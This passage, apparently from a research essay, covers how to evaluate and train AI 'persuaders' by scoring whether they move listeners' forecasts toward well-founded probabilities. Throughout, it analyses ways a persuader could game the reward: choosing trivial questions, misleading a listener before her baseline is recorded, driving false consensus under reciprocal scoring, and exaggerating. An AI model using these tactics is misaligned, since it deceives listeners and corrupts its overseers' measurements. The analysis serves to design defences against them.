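3. Between March and December 2027, will restaurant employment fall by a larger percentage in the districts along the border than in the adjoining districts of a neighbouring country that left its minimum wage alone?

The third question also needs the neighbour's official figures. All three questions specify the first published figures because statistics offices revise their estimates, sometimes enough to change the answer.

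The biggest loss in this rewriting is the claim about cause. A slump in world trade could push unemployment above 5% even if the wage law did no harm, and a boom could hide real damage, so a listener who understands the policy well might still score poorly on the first two questions. The border comparison is closer to the critic's meaning, since most shocks affect both sides, but it covers only one industry in a few districts. None of the questions covers effects that take ten years to appear. The word "hurt" also involves a judgment that statistics can't settle. If a million people earn more and 20,000 lose their jobs, people can agree on both figures and still disagree about whether the policy did harm.

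Metaculus suggests that question writers replace the ambiguous "When will the United States collapse?" with a question about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. That question is clear, but a country could lose many points without collapsing. A question's detailed rules can also differ from its headline. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* discusses a market about debt on the betting exchange Kalshi, where traders lost money because of such a mismatch. A persuader trained on questions like this learns to forecast the outcome under the detailed rules, while its listeners may remember only the headline. Testers should therefore report improvements on the questions they asked, and not claim that listeners understand "the economy" better.

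### Known facts, past events and future events

Questions about known facts, such as whether Peru has more inhabitants than Venezuela, give the fastest feedback because a tester can score the answers at once. However, a listener at home can look up the answer, and the score is then weak evidence about the persuader. Supervision prevents this, but a persuader that knows the answer still does best by making the listener certain of it. Such questions can show whether an AI misleads people, but they give it no practice at bringing a listener to a probability of 0.8.

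A developer can avoid waiting for questions to resolve by asking a language model about events that happened after its knowledge cut-off, the date its training data ends. The training data doesn't include the outcomes, so the model still has to forecast them. For example, the developer can ask about an event from last spring, supply only news from before that event, and score the result immediately.

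The danger is leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leakage through the material a model receives from leakage through its training data. Asking about events after the training cut-off protects only against leakage through training data, and developers don't always know the cut-off date. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found no official cut-off for the Qwen3 models they trained, and the models gave inconsistent dates when asked. The researchers therefore tested only on events after April 2025, when Qwen3's developers released the models. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a system that replays past events for forecasting models, includes an instruction to forecast "never from prior memory of how this event turned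 out". But a model given this instruction still has any memory of the outcome, and it is hard to check whether the model ignored that memory.

Search engines leak answers in less obvious ways, because publishers update articles without changing the date and the ranking of results can reflect later events. Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly snapshots of news sites instead of search engines, and took only articles from at least a month before each question's resolution date. This can still fail if the press reports an event late, because an article from before the supposed resolution date may already contain the answer.

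Leakage can teach a persuader to express more confidence than its evidence justifies, because an AI that remembers the outcome can push its listener to certainty and get a near-perfect score. Human listeners may also remember the events. Past events therefore work best with a surrogate reader, a model that stands in for human listeners during training, and its knowledge cut-off must also fall before the events. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a fixed question set soon becomes useless for testing new models, because their training data may include the answers.

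Questions about future events avoid these problems because nobody knows the answers yet, but they take time to resolve. ForecastBench is a continuously updated test of AI forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, a model joins the main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts, and each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions from prediction platforms, including Metaculus and Polymarket.

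Market and dataset questions test different abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that market questions often require judgment about new, one-off events, while AI systems may have an advantage on dataset questions because these involve looking up data and finding base rates. Market questions are closer to what people argue about, but they usually come with a public forecast that a persuader could repeat. Dataset questions resolve sooner. A preliminary leaderboard ranks models once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons and the dataset type. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point applies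 to any test that reports early results.

A 50-day delay is tolerable for a test but not for training. If Turtel and colleagues had waited 50 days for new outcomes at each of their experiment's 200 training steps, training would have taken 27 years. A sensible approach is to train on past events with surrogate readers, then test on future events with people.

### Generating and resolving questions automatically

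Both training and testing need many questions, and writing them by hand is slow. Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, automated the whole process. They started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had AI agents search the web and draft rough questions about what might happen next. Other agents added definitions, dates and sources, producing 14,073 complete questions. A third set of agents checked whether each question was unambiguous, worth forecasting and possible to resolve automatically. After they filtered the questions and removed duplicates, 1,499 remained. The system wrote these in the week around 1 October 2025, and they were due to resolve between 15 October and 31 December.

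In January 2026, three AI agents looked up each answer, and a fourth, running on a different model, decided the 131 cases where they disagreed. An expert then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found that the system had answered two incorrectly and should have annulled two others. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system resolves 4.9% of questions incorrectly, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Outside forecasters read 149 of the questions and rejected 12, or about 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

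Random errors of this size do limited damage. If the system reversed 2% of outcomes at random, an event with a true chance of 0.99 would appear to happen about 97% of the time, so the persuader would do best by leaving listeners with a credence of 0.97. If the true chance were 0.8, the best credence would barely change. Systematic errors are worse. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Three of the agents found no reports and got the answer wrong, because the absence of news is poor evidence about an obscure event. A persuader rewarded on many such resolutions would learn to tell people that obscure events don't happen.

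Human checking took 13 minutes per question on average, so the full set would take about 325 hours. Checking and scoring only a sample would take less time. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that proper scores keep their incentives when there is only some chance of verification. The sample has to be random, and neither the persuader nor the listener should know which questions are in it.

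Chandak and colleagues used past news to produce questions on a larger scale. One language model generated about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,321 articles. Another model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and later filters reduced the set to 52,183. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their text before editing. Training a model on unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse, perhaps because it learned to look for answers in the question text. In a final check, a model that could read the source articles answered 95% of the finished questions correctly. This suggests that the articles support the answers, but it doesn't show that the articles were right or appeared promptly.

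Most of these questions ask for a name or a place, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. To get a credence, the tester must turn them into yes-or-no questions about particular candidate answers. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should choose those answers, or the list may give the correct one away.

### Claims that resolve too late

Many important claims concern outcomes decades away, so one approach is to ask about a cluster of early signs instead. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends signs that correlate strongly with the distant outcome but weakly with one another, so that each adds new information. For the claim that a sea wall will fail by 2060, the signs might be the rate of settling at the next survey, repair spending over the next two years, and the number of storms that send water over the top.

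One proposed way to choose between possible signs is an "evidence ratio". Forecasters estimate the chance of the later outcome twice, once assuming that the sign appears and once assuming that it doesn't. The ratio is the difference between the two average estimates, divided by the typical disagreement among forecasters. In one illustration, the chance of very rapid economic growth by 2045 is 45% if AI passes a demanding programming test by 2030 and 10% if it doesn't. If estimates typically vary by 10 points in each case, the ratio is 3.5. For a baseball result that changes nobody's estimate, the ratio is 0. The ratio measures what forecasters believe about the connection between sign and outcome, so a useless sign can still get a high value if they are all wrong.

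Conditional questions ask what will happen if some other event occurs, such as "If parliament passes the wage law by December, will unemployment reach 5% next year?" The tester scores the answer if the law passes and cancels the question otherwise. The difference between this forecast and one for the case where the law fails may not be the law's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments were more likely to impose mandates when many people were dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still believe that mandates save lives. The paper proposes asking what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This isolates the effect, but if the government does nothing, there is no outcome to resolve the question.

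### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for such questions. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that don't communicate. Each person's score depends on the squared gap between their forecast and the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to research carefully and report honestly scores best by doing the same, since the truth is what the two teams have in common. The organiser can calculate the scores the same day, even for a question about 2060. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used predictions of other people's forecasts for this reason.

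The best evidence for the method comes from questions that did resolve. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the second group was about as accurate as the first (−0.52 against −0.53, where lower is better), and both did better than the third (−0.34). On another measure, which covered the full range of each person's forecasts, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

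Lehmann points out that participants in this experiment were predicting experts whom they probably trusted more than themselves, which gave them a stronger reason to look for the truth than two equal teams predicting each other would have. A second study did use two teams of skilled forecasters, who estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. Their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, which did resolve. Their pooled median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The teams' close agreement on the policies therefore doesn't show that either was right about them.

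With a persuader, the method becomes much riskier. Suppose the well-founded probability of an event by 2060 is 0.2. A persuader that talks honestly with both teams might leave one median at 0.18 and the other at 0.25, so a forecaster who gives one median receives a penalty of 0.0049 when scored against the other. If the persuader instead convinces everyone that the probability is 0.9, the penalty is zero. The reward depends only on agreement, which is what Goldman objected to in his case of a flat-earth consensus. The persuader doesn't need to plan this, because training will favour any message that makes people give the same number. It also doesn't need to talk with both teams directly if the second team does its research with the same AI model.

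Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a simple game that paid them for matching reports. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and were less truthful than people paid a flat fee. The game made this easy, but training also repeats a task many times and reinforces whatever is rewarded.

Keeping the second team away from the persuader prevents this but gives the persuader a reason to hedge again. If the persuader has good evidence that the probability is 0.2 and the isolated team forecasts 0.5, it receives a penalty of 0.09 for moving its listener to 0.2 and none for leaving her at 0.5. Karger and colleagues rely on large teams to make private information rare. If each of 50 members has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This assumption might not hold for an AI that has read far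 more than 50 people have.

Reciprocal scores are therefore better as a provisional check than as a training reward. The reference team should work from documents the tester has chosen, without seeing the persuader's messages. The 2022 report by Karger and colleagues also suggests asking for a reciprocal forecast alongside every slow question. If testers do the same with questions that resolve soon, they can check whether moving listeners' forecasts towards the reference team's also moves them towards the truth.

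### Value judgments get no score

A persuader should receive no score for changing a listener's mind about a pure value judgment, such as whether the tram was worth building, because no outcome will settle it. Asking whether 60% of residents will say in a 2028 poll that the tram was worth the money would give a question that resolves, but it would measure popularity, and a majority can be mistaken about what is worthwhile. Reciprocal scoring would be worse, because it would reward the persuader for making people's values more alike.

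Testers can still score the factual parts of such an argument, like passenger numbers and costs. But an AI could score well on these while also pressing its own values on listeners, and its forecast score would not show it.

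## Keeping the persuader from profiting by easy questions

A proper score rewards a persuader for bringing its listener to the right probability on whatever question they discuss. If the persuader has any influence over the choice of question, the score also rewards it for steering toward easy ones.

Suppose one AI talks with a man who puts the chance that a scheduled election will go ahead on time at 0.97, and brings him to the well-founded probability of 0.99. Another AI talks with a woman who puts the chance of an interest-rate cut at 0.5, and brings her to the well-founded probability of 0.6. Neither AI could have done better with the evidence available. But the expected Brier score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the election and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the rate cut, so the first AI gets a penalty about 24 times smaller even though it taught its listener almost nothing.

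Forecasting tournaments have the same problem. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that people who choose their own questions can improve their Brier scores by picking easier ones. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), Jenkins and Cardei had seven language models forecast the same 40 events from the prediction platform Manifold. Differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variance in Brier scores, and differences between models for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the 0.5% precisely, and the 85% includes luck, since a surprising outcome worsens every model's score. Even so, a persuader with a slightly easier set of questions could well outscore a better one.

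### Scoring the improvement

The obvious remedy is to score the change in the listener's forecast. If b is her baseline credence, q her final credence and x the outcome, then

Gain score = (b − x)² − (q − x)²

This is the Brier score she would have had without the conversation minus the one she ended with, so higher is better. If the event has probability p, the two expected Brier scores are (b − p)² + p(1 − p) and (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The uncertainty term is the same in both and cancels:

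Expected gain = (b − p)² − (q − p)²

The persuader now earns (0.97 − 0.99)² = 0.0004 for the election conversation and (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01 for the rate-cut conversation, which reverses the ranking. The gain score also keeps the Brier score's incentive, because once the tester has recorded b, the persuader can affect only the second term, which is still best at q = p.

The log score gives the same order, with expected gains of 0.009 for the election and 0.020 for the rate cut. The difference is smaller because the log score is more sensitive to ratios.

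Individual gains are very noisy. The woman's move from 0.5 to 0.6 produces a gain of 0.09 if the bank cuts rates and −0.11 if it doesn't. The average gain of 0.01 would reach twice its standard error only after nearly 400 independent questions like this one.

The gain score makes no difference in some training set-ups. If a developer uses GRPO and tries every message in a group on the same listener and question, the baseline score shifts all the rewards equally, and subtracting the group average removes this shift. The gain score is useful when a developer compares results across questions or listeners, or when the persuader can influence which ones it gets.

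### Paying for each change in a forecast

Economists already use payments of this kind. Robin Hanson designed market scoring rules to combine many people's knowledge into one forecast. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) describes them as "sequentially shared scoring rules". The market always displays a current forecast, which anyone can replace. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. Traders can expect to make money if they improve the forecast and lose money if they make it worse, and they get nothing if they repeat it.

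As Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows, these payments add up simply. Write S(q) for the score of forecast q, with higher scores better. For a chain of forecasts from q₀ to q₃, the total is

[S(q₁) − S(q₀)] + [S(q₂) − S(q₁)] + [S(q₃) − S(q₂)] = S(q₃) − S(q₀)

Each intermediate forecast's score is added once and subtracted once, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's, however many people traded in between.

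The same sum applies to a persuader that changes a listener's mind several times. Suppose the AI misleads Ana about the tram, taking her from 0.5 to 0.2, and then corrects her to 0.8. If the tram opens, the AI scores 0.25 − 0.64 = −0.39 for the first move and 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60 for the correction. The total is 0.21, the same as if it had taken her straight to 0.8. If the tram doesn't open, the AI scores −0.39 by either route.

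The AI therefore can't profit by creating an error and then fixing it, as long as every step counts equally. A developer who rewards improvements but sets losses to zero breaks this rule. If the tram opens, misleading Ana first would then earn the AI 0.60 instead of 0.21.

Even when every step counts, the AI loses nothing by misleading Ana for a while and then correcting her, although she might renew her parking permit while her credence is 0.2. A developer can discourage this by giving less weight to later changes. If Ana's well-founded probability is 0.8, the misleading step has an expected value of −0.27 and the correction 0.36, for a total of 0.09. Counting the correction at only 90% of its value lowers the total to 0.054, while an AI that informs her straight away still gets 0.09.

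Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, propose this kind of discounting for a different reason. A trader who acts more than once in a market can move the forecast the wrong way, wait for others to trade on the false signal, and then profit by correcting their errors. The same could happen with two persuaders. Suppose one AI moves Ana's forecast from 0.5 to 0.2, and a second AI, misled by what she now tells it, moves it to 0.1. The first AI then returns and moves it to 0.8. The expected payments still total 0.09, but the first AI earns 0.22 and the second loses 0.13.

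Whether traders can profit by bluffing in the market model depends on how their information is related. If each customer knows only whether their own purchase broke, and the market is about the quality of the materials, Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is the only equilibrium. If each voter knows only their own vote, and the market is about who will win, honest trading is not an equilibrium. A developer may find it hard to tell which case a set of persuaders resembles, so assigning one persuader to each listener and question is safer.

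### How a persuader can inflate its gain score

Gain scores create new temptations. The table shows expected scores for several conversations, all of which leave the listener at the well-founded probability.

| Conversation | Baseline → final credence | Final Brier score (lower is better) | Gain score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0004 |
| Rate cut | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
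| Tram, with Ana | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Council meeting nobody has heard of | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.24 |
| Tram, with a misinformed listener | 0.10 → 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Tram, after the AI has lowered Ana's baseline | 0.20 → 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The council meeting is a case of trivial ignorance. If a tester asks Ana whether a distant town's council will hold its scheduled meeting next Tuesday, she may give a probability of 0.5 because she has no idea. An AI can then tell her that such meetings almost always go ahead, which earns it as much as 24 conversations about interest rates would. She has learned something she had no use for and could have found out in a minute.

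A persuader can also seek out badly misinformed listeners. Correcting them is valuable, and a developer might reasonably want more of it. But an AI that talks only with people whose forecasts start at 0.1 will look far more skilled than one that talks with people like Ana, even if both say the same things.

Jenkins and Cardei studied this problem in language models' own forecasts. They gave each model four levels of information, from nothing to a full briefing, and measured how steeply its forecasts moved towards the right answer as the information increased. A model that starts close to the answer has little room to move. The models' ranking by this movement barely matched their ranking by final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. When they controlled for each model's starting score, the estimated link between early movement and final accuracy became about three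 times as strong. The size of the problem varies, though, and on one of three question sets the models that started out worse moved less. Comparing persuaders only on listeners with similar baselines is still a sensible precaution.

They also recommend reporting movement as a share of the room available. This is useful for analysis but would make a bad reward. Suppose a listener is at 0.3 and the well-founded probability is 0.6. She has 0.7 of room to move up if the event happens, but only 0.3 of room to move down if it doesn't. Dividing by the room therefore makes a correct step down worth more than twice as much as a correct step up of the same size. Moving her to 0.6 earns an expected −0.14, while moving her to 0 earns an expected 0.14, so the AI does best by convincing her that a likely event is impossible.

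Lowering the baseline before the tester records it may be the most harmful trick. If Ana uses the AI every day, it could tell her on Monday that the signalling contract has collapsed, then give her the full picture on Tuesday, after a tester has recorded her baseline as 0.2. Its expected gain would be 0.36 instead of 0.09. Training will reinforce any habit of early pessimism that happens to precede large gains. Hanson's case for honest reporting depends on traders being unable to change the previous report, but here the persuader can change it. The tester must therefore record the baseline before the AI discusses the topic with the listener or, for an assistant in daily use, estimate it from similar people who don't use that assistant.

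### Taking the choice away from the persuader

The simplest defence against easy questions is to let a third party choose the questions and assign listeners at random. The persuader then can't seek out trivial facts that listeners don't know, or people who are misinformed. The drawback is that real users bring their own questions, and an AI that does well on the third party's list may do worse on theirs. If it learns what the list usually contains, it may neglect everything else.

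Whoever prepares the material should not know the outcomes. In an earlier version of their experiment, Jenkins and Cardei had a language model write the briefings. The model knew each outcome but was instructed not to reveal it. These briefings raised the average probability given to the right answer from 0.52 to 0.69. When the writer didn't know the outcomes, the average rose only to 0.57. An audit found explicit leaks in fewer than 2% of cases, so the informed writer may have chosen evidence that pointed the right way without stating the answer. The uninformed writer may also have had weaker evidence. In either case, a test on past events could greatly exaggerate what a persuader adds.

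A stronger defence is to draw the questions at random after the conversation. The tester writes, say, 40 questions about the city's transport plans, lets Ana and the AI discuss the subject for ten minutes, and then asks her five of them. One AI might teach her the answers to four particular questions, gaining 0.09 on each and nothing on the rest, for an average of 0.009 across all 40. Another might explain why the city's projects tend to run late, gaining 0.01 on every question. If the AIs knew the test would be those four questions, the narrow approach would win by 0.09 to 0.01. With a random draw, the general explanation gains slightly more on average.

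This should encourage a persuader to pass on broad understanding, but it makes the test less sensitive, since most questions will be about things the conversation barely covered. Recording baselines is also awkward, because if Ana answers all 40 questions beforehand, she knows what the tester cares about and may steer the conversation there. Taking baselines from a comparable group avoids this problem, but it requires more participants and gives a less precise estimate of what Ana herself believed.

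### Adjusting for difficulty

Sometimes a developer can't give every persuader the same questions, for example when comparing models released a year apart. ForecastBench has this problem with forecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that raw Brier scores worked while everyone answered the same questions but became misleading when the question sets diverged. They introduced a correction, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) writes in this form:

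Adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty by treating each score as the sum of a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. *An IRT forecasting model* uses a similar method from educational testing to estimate people's expertise and the features of events together.

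Apart from the constant, the adjustment for market questions is a gain score with the sign reversed and the market price as its baseline. Suppose the market puts the tram at 0.78 and the AI simply reads Ana the price. She moves from 0.5 to 0.78 and gains 0.0896 of a possible 0.09 over her own baseline, although the AI has added nothing to the information already in the price. The gain over her own baseline is the better reward because she is better informed, but the comparison with the market shows whether the AI contributes any knowledge of its own.

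Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market price available to them. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of entries tested.

Difficulty adjustment makes comparisons fairer. Dominus cites a simulation by ForecastBench's organisers in which adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. But a persuader could still look better than it was by steering its listeners towards questions on which the market was unsure. In the live data, the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. The difference was 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' average lead over the market, though it was only 0.013 among the strongest entries.

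The adjustment also becomes less reliable as question sets overlap less. When Bastani and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with superforecasters, the two had no questions in common, so the comparison depended entirely on other models that shared questions with each. A developer testing persuaders over several years can reduce this problem by retesting some older versions in every new round.

### Comparing persuaders on the same question

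With enough listeners, a tester can avoid estimating difficulty. Several persuaders discuss the same question with randomly assigned listeners, and the tester compares each persuader's score with the average of the others. This cancels the question's uncertainty and much of the luck in how it resolves. Metaculus takes this approach with its Peer score, which compares a prediction with all the others on the same question (Metaculus, *Scores FAQ*). *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of a local crowd forecast, which is the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average score of all the AI systems that answered.

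Some researchers also divide by the standard deviation of the scores on each question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* does this to rank forecasters afterwards, which is reasonable, but dividing this way in a reward would bring back the overconfidence it causes in GRPO.

Peer comparison needs several conversations for every question, and it can't show whether any of the persuaders is helpful. If Ana's well-founded probability is 0.8 and three AIs leave their listeners at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the third gets a good peer score even though all three have made people's forecasts worse. Testers should therefore report the ordinary gain alongside the peer score. Persuaders scored this way also benefit when their rivals do badly, so they should be unable to influence one another's listeners.

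### Importance, refusals and changes of topic

Neither gain scores nor peer comparisons reflect how much a question matters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are like coin tosses and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another forecaster, who knows nothing about the rare events but improves the score on the coin-toss questions from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.1 and so looks better. The ranking is the same when measured by gains over the base rates, because the first forecaster's average gain is 0.024 and the second's is 0.05. Yet if the rare events are floods, most people would prefer the forecaster who can predict them.

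A tester can correct this by multiplying each gain by a weight for importance. If the flood questions count ten times as much as the others, the flood expert wins easily, and if questions about obscure council meetings get a weight near zero, a persuader gains little from them. Reasonable people will disagree about the weights, however. The listener is a natural choice to set them, but she should do it before the conversation. Otherwise the persuader can gain by convincing her that its best subjects are the important ones.

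The weights also mustn't depend on the outcome. Suppose a developer counts a flood question ten times as much if the flood happens. When the true chance of a flood is 5%, the persuader then does best by leaving its listener with a forecast of about 34%, because the penalty for a missed flood is much larger than the penalty for a false alarm.

A persuader that can't choose its questions might still refuse the hard ones. If the tester averages only over completed conversations, an AI that discusses one council meeting and declines 99 other questions scores 0.24, far above what it could average by answering them all. ForecastBench guards against selective answering by requiring forecasts on 95% of questions and filling in missing ones with 0.5. For a persuader, counting every assigned conversation is fairer, with a gain of zero for a refusal because the listener's forecast doesn't change. The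 AI then has no reason to refuse when it can help, and it can decline without a penalty when it has nothing to add. An extra penalty for refusing would push it to speak even when it expected to do slight harm. With a penalty of 0.02, it would score better by going ahead with any conversation whose expected gain was above −0.02.

Changing the subject is harder to prevent. If Ana asks about the tram and the AI spends ten minutes on the council meeting, a tester could have a judge mark the conversation down. But a good adviser sometimes changes the subject for the listener's benefit, perhaps by pointing out that her parking permit is refundable, which makes the tram's opening date much less important to her, and a judge will sometimes penalize this by mistake. It is usually better to settle the questions from Ana's original request and score only those, so that the AI gains nothing by talking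 about something else. The AI then gets no credit for telling her about the refund, but it isn't penalized either, unless it leaves too little time for the tram.

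## Measuring what people believe before and after the conversation

To use a gain score, a tester has to know the listener's credence before and after the conversation, and has to know that the conversation caused the difference. Suppose Ana says 0.5 on Monday, talks with the AI, and says 0.8 on Tuesday. The AI may have informed her. But the evening news may also have reported that the line passed its safety inspection, or she may have thought properly about the question for the first time. A test that can tell these explanations apart has five steps:

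1. The listener reads the question and its resolution criteria and states a baseline credence, before the AI has discussed the topic with her.
2. The tester assigns her at random to talk with the AI or to join a control group.
3. She talks with the AI, while the control group spends the same amount of time on another activity.
4. Both groups state a final credence on a separate page, which the AI can't see or comment on.
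5. Some days or weeks later, but before the question resolves, both groups state their credences again.

### What each step rules out

People in the control group live through the same news and answer the same question twice. If their activity is to think about the question, they also have as long to consider it. These influences should change credences about equally in both groups, so the AI's effect is

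average gain with the AI − average gain in the control group

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people's ratings of true and false statements moved 0.35 points towards the truth when an AI took part, but 0.10 points in a control group. With only a before-and-after comparison, all 0.35 points would have seemed to come from the AI.

Both groups must answer on the same days, or they will have seen different news. The random assignment should come after the baseline, because someone who knows she will get expert help may not bother to think about her first answer. Hackenburg and colleagues used this order in their experiments with debaters and canvassers. The separate page in step 4 stops the AI from coaching the listener as she answers, and makes it easier for her to disagree with it after ten minutes of friendly conversation.

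A control group doesn't remove every effect of being asked twice. Someone who has just said 50% may want to seem consistent, and so change her answer less after a conversation than she otherwise would. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found that asking before and after gave much the same results as asking only afterwards. But in a larger study, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six political experiments on 13,163 Americans and found that asking twice shrank the measured effects by about 20%. Putting more questions between the two measurements didn't help. They still recommend asking twice in most cases, because it roughly halved the standard errors.

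For a gain score, a 20% shrinkage does little harm. If a listener covers a share s of the distance from her baseline to the well-founded probability, she gets this share of the possible gain:

1 − (1 − s)²

With s at 0.8, that is 96%. However, the same shrinkage raises the score of a persuader that exaggerates. If it would have moved Ana from 0.5 to certainty, but she stops at 0.9 because she wants to seem consistent, its expected gain rises from 0.05 to 0.08. A tester can check for this shrinkage by skipping the baseline for a random subset of listeners and comparing their final credences with everyone else's.

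Beliefs need to be measured before the conversation because asking people afterwards whether they changed their minds is unreliable. Jordan and colleagues found that half of the respondents whose answers had changed reported no change.

Testers can recruit fewer listeners by putting each one through both conditions, for example by having them discuss the tram with the AI and a new bridge without it. But what listeners learn in the first round can carry over to the second. If the AI teaches Ana how often building projects run late, she will also forecast the bridge better, and the AI's advantage will look smaller than it is. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that combining the two rounds shifts the estimate by half of any difference in carryover between the two orders. If the AI's true effect is 0.01, and listeners who meet it first do 0.004 better in their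 later control round, the combined estimate is 0.008. Many researchers test for carryover and combine the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test has less statistical power than the test for the main effect, and that the resulting confidence intervals usually miss the true value too often. Testers can always use the first round alone, which is still a valid experiment.

Trust can also carry over from one conversation to the next. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with an AI. In one experiment, the AI argued for a wrong answer on the last question. When students had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, 67% followed an AI that had always been right, and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the AI's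 record made no significant difference. A tester who wants to measure the effect of a single conversation should therefore not reveal outcomes between conversations.

### Asking again later

An improved credence is of little use to someone who has to decide next month if it fades overnight. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. In their earlier study of conversational AI, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. If credences faded at the same rates, a listener whom the AI had brought to the right probability would keep about two-fifths of her gain after a month and about 15% after five to ten months. Forecasts may fade differently from opinions, since people keep getting new information about the event.

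The delayed answer also helps to show whether listeners meant what they said. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please the researchers. This is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it applies less to the other 11, which could have been either real persuasion that faded or politeness.

People who enjoyed the conversation may be more willing to return for the delayed measurement, which would bias the comparison. Testers should compare return rates between groups, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, and check whether the result holds under reasonable assumptions about the people who dropped out. Whether the immediate or delayed credence matters more depends on the decision. If Ana must renew her parking permit tonight, the immediate credence matters more.

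### Choosing the comparison

"The AI helped" can mean several things, depending on what the control group did.

| What the control group gets | What the AI group's extra gain measures |
|---|---|
| The same time on an unrelated topic | The AI's help plus the benefit of thinking about the question |
| The same time to think about the question, without AI | What the AI adds to a listener's own effort |
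| A conversation with a weaker AI | The improvement from one system to another |
| A written briefing from the same AI | What a conversation adds to a text |
| Only the AI's probability | What explanation and discussion add to a number |

Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat neutrally with an AI about an unrelated topic. This suits a study of persuasion, but in a forecasting test it would credit the AI with whatever people could have worked out alone. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, instead gave their control group a weaker AI that offered no forecasts, partly so that these participants wouldn't rush through the questions. This makes effort more equal, but it can't show how people would have done without an AI. For most purposes, the best basic control is to give people the same amount of time with the question and an ordinary search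 engine, since that is what many listeners would otherwise use.

Evidence is mixed on whether conversation persuades people more than a static message. The earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a randomized trial, found no significant difference between a chatbot and a single AI message. Both studies measured how much people's views or intentions changed, so they don't show whether conversation makes forecasts more accurate.

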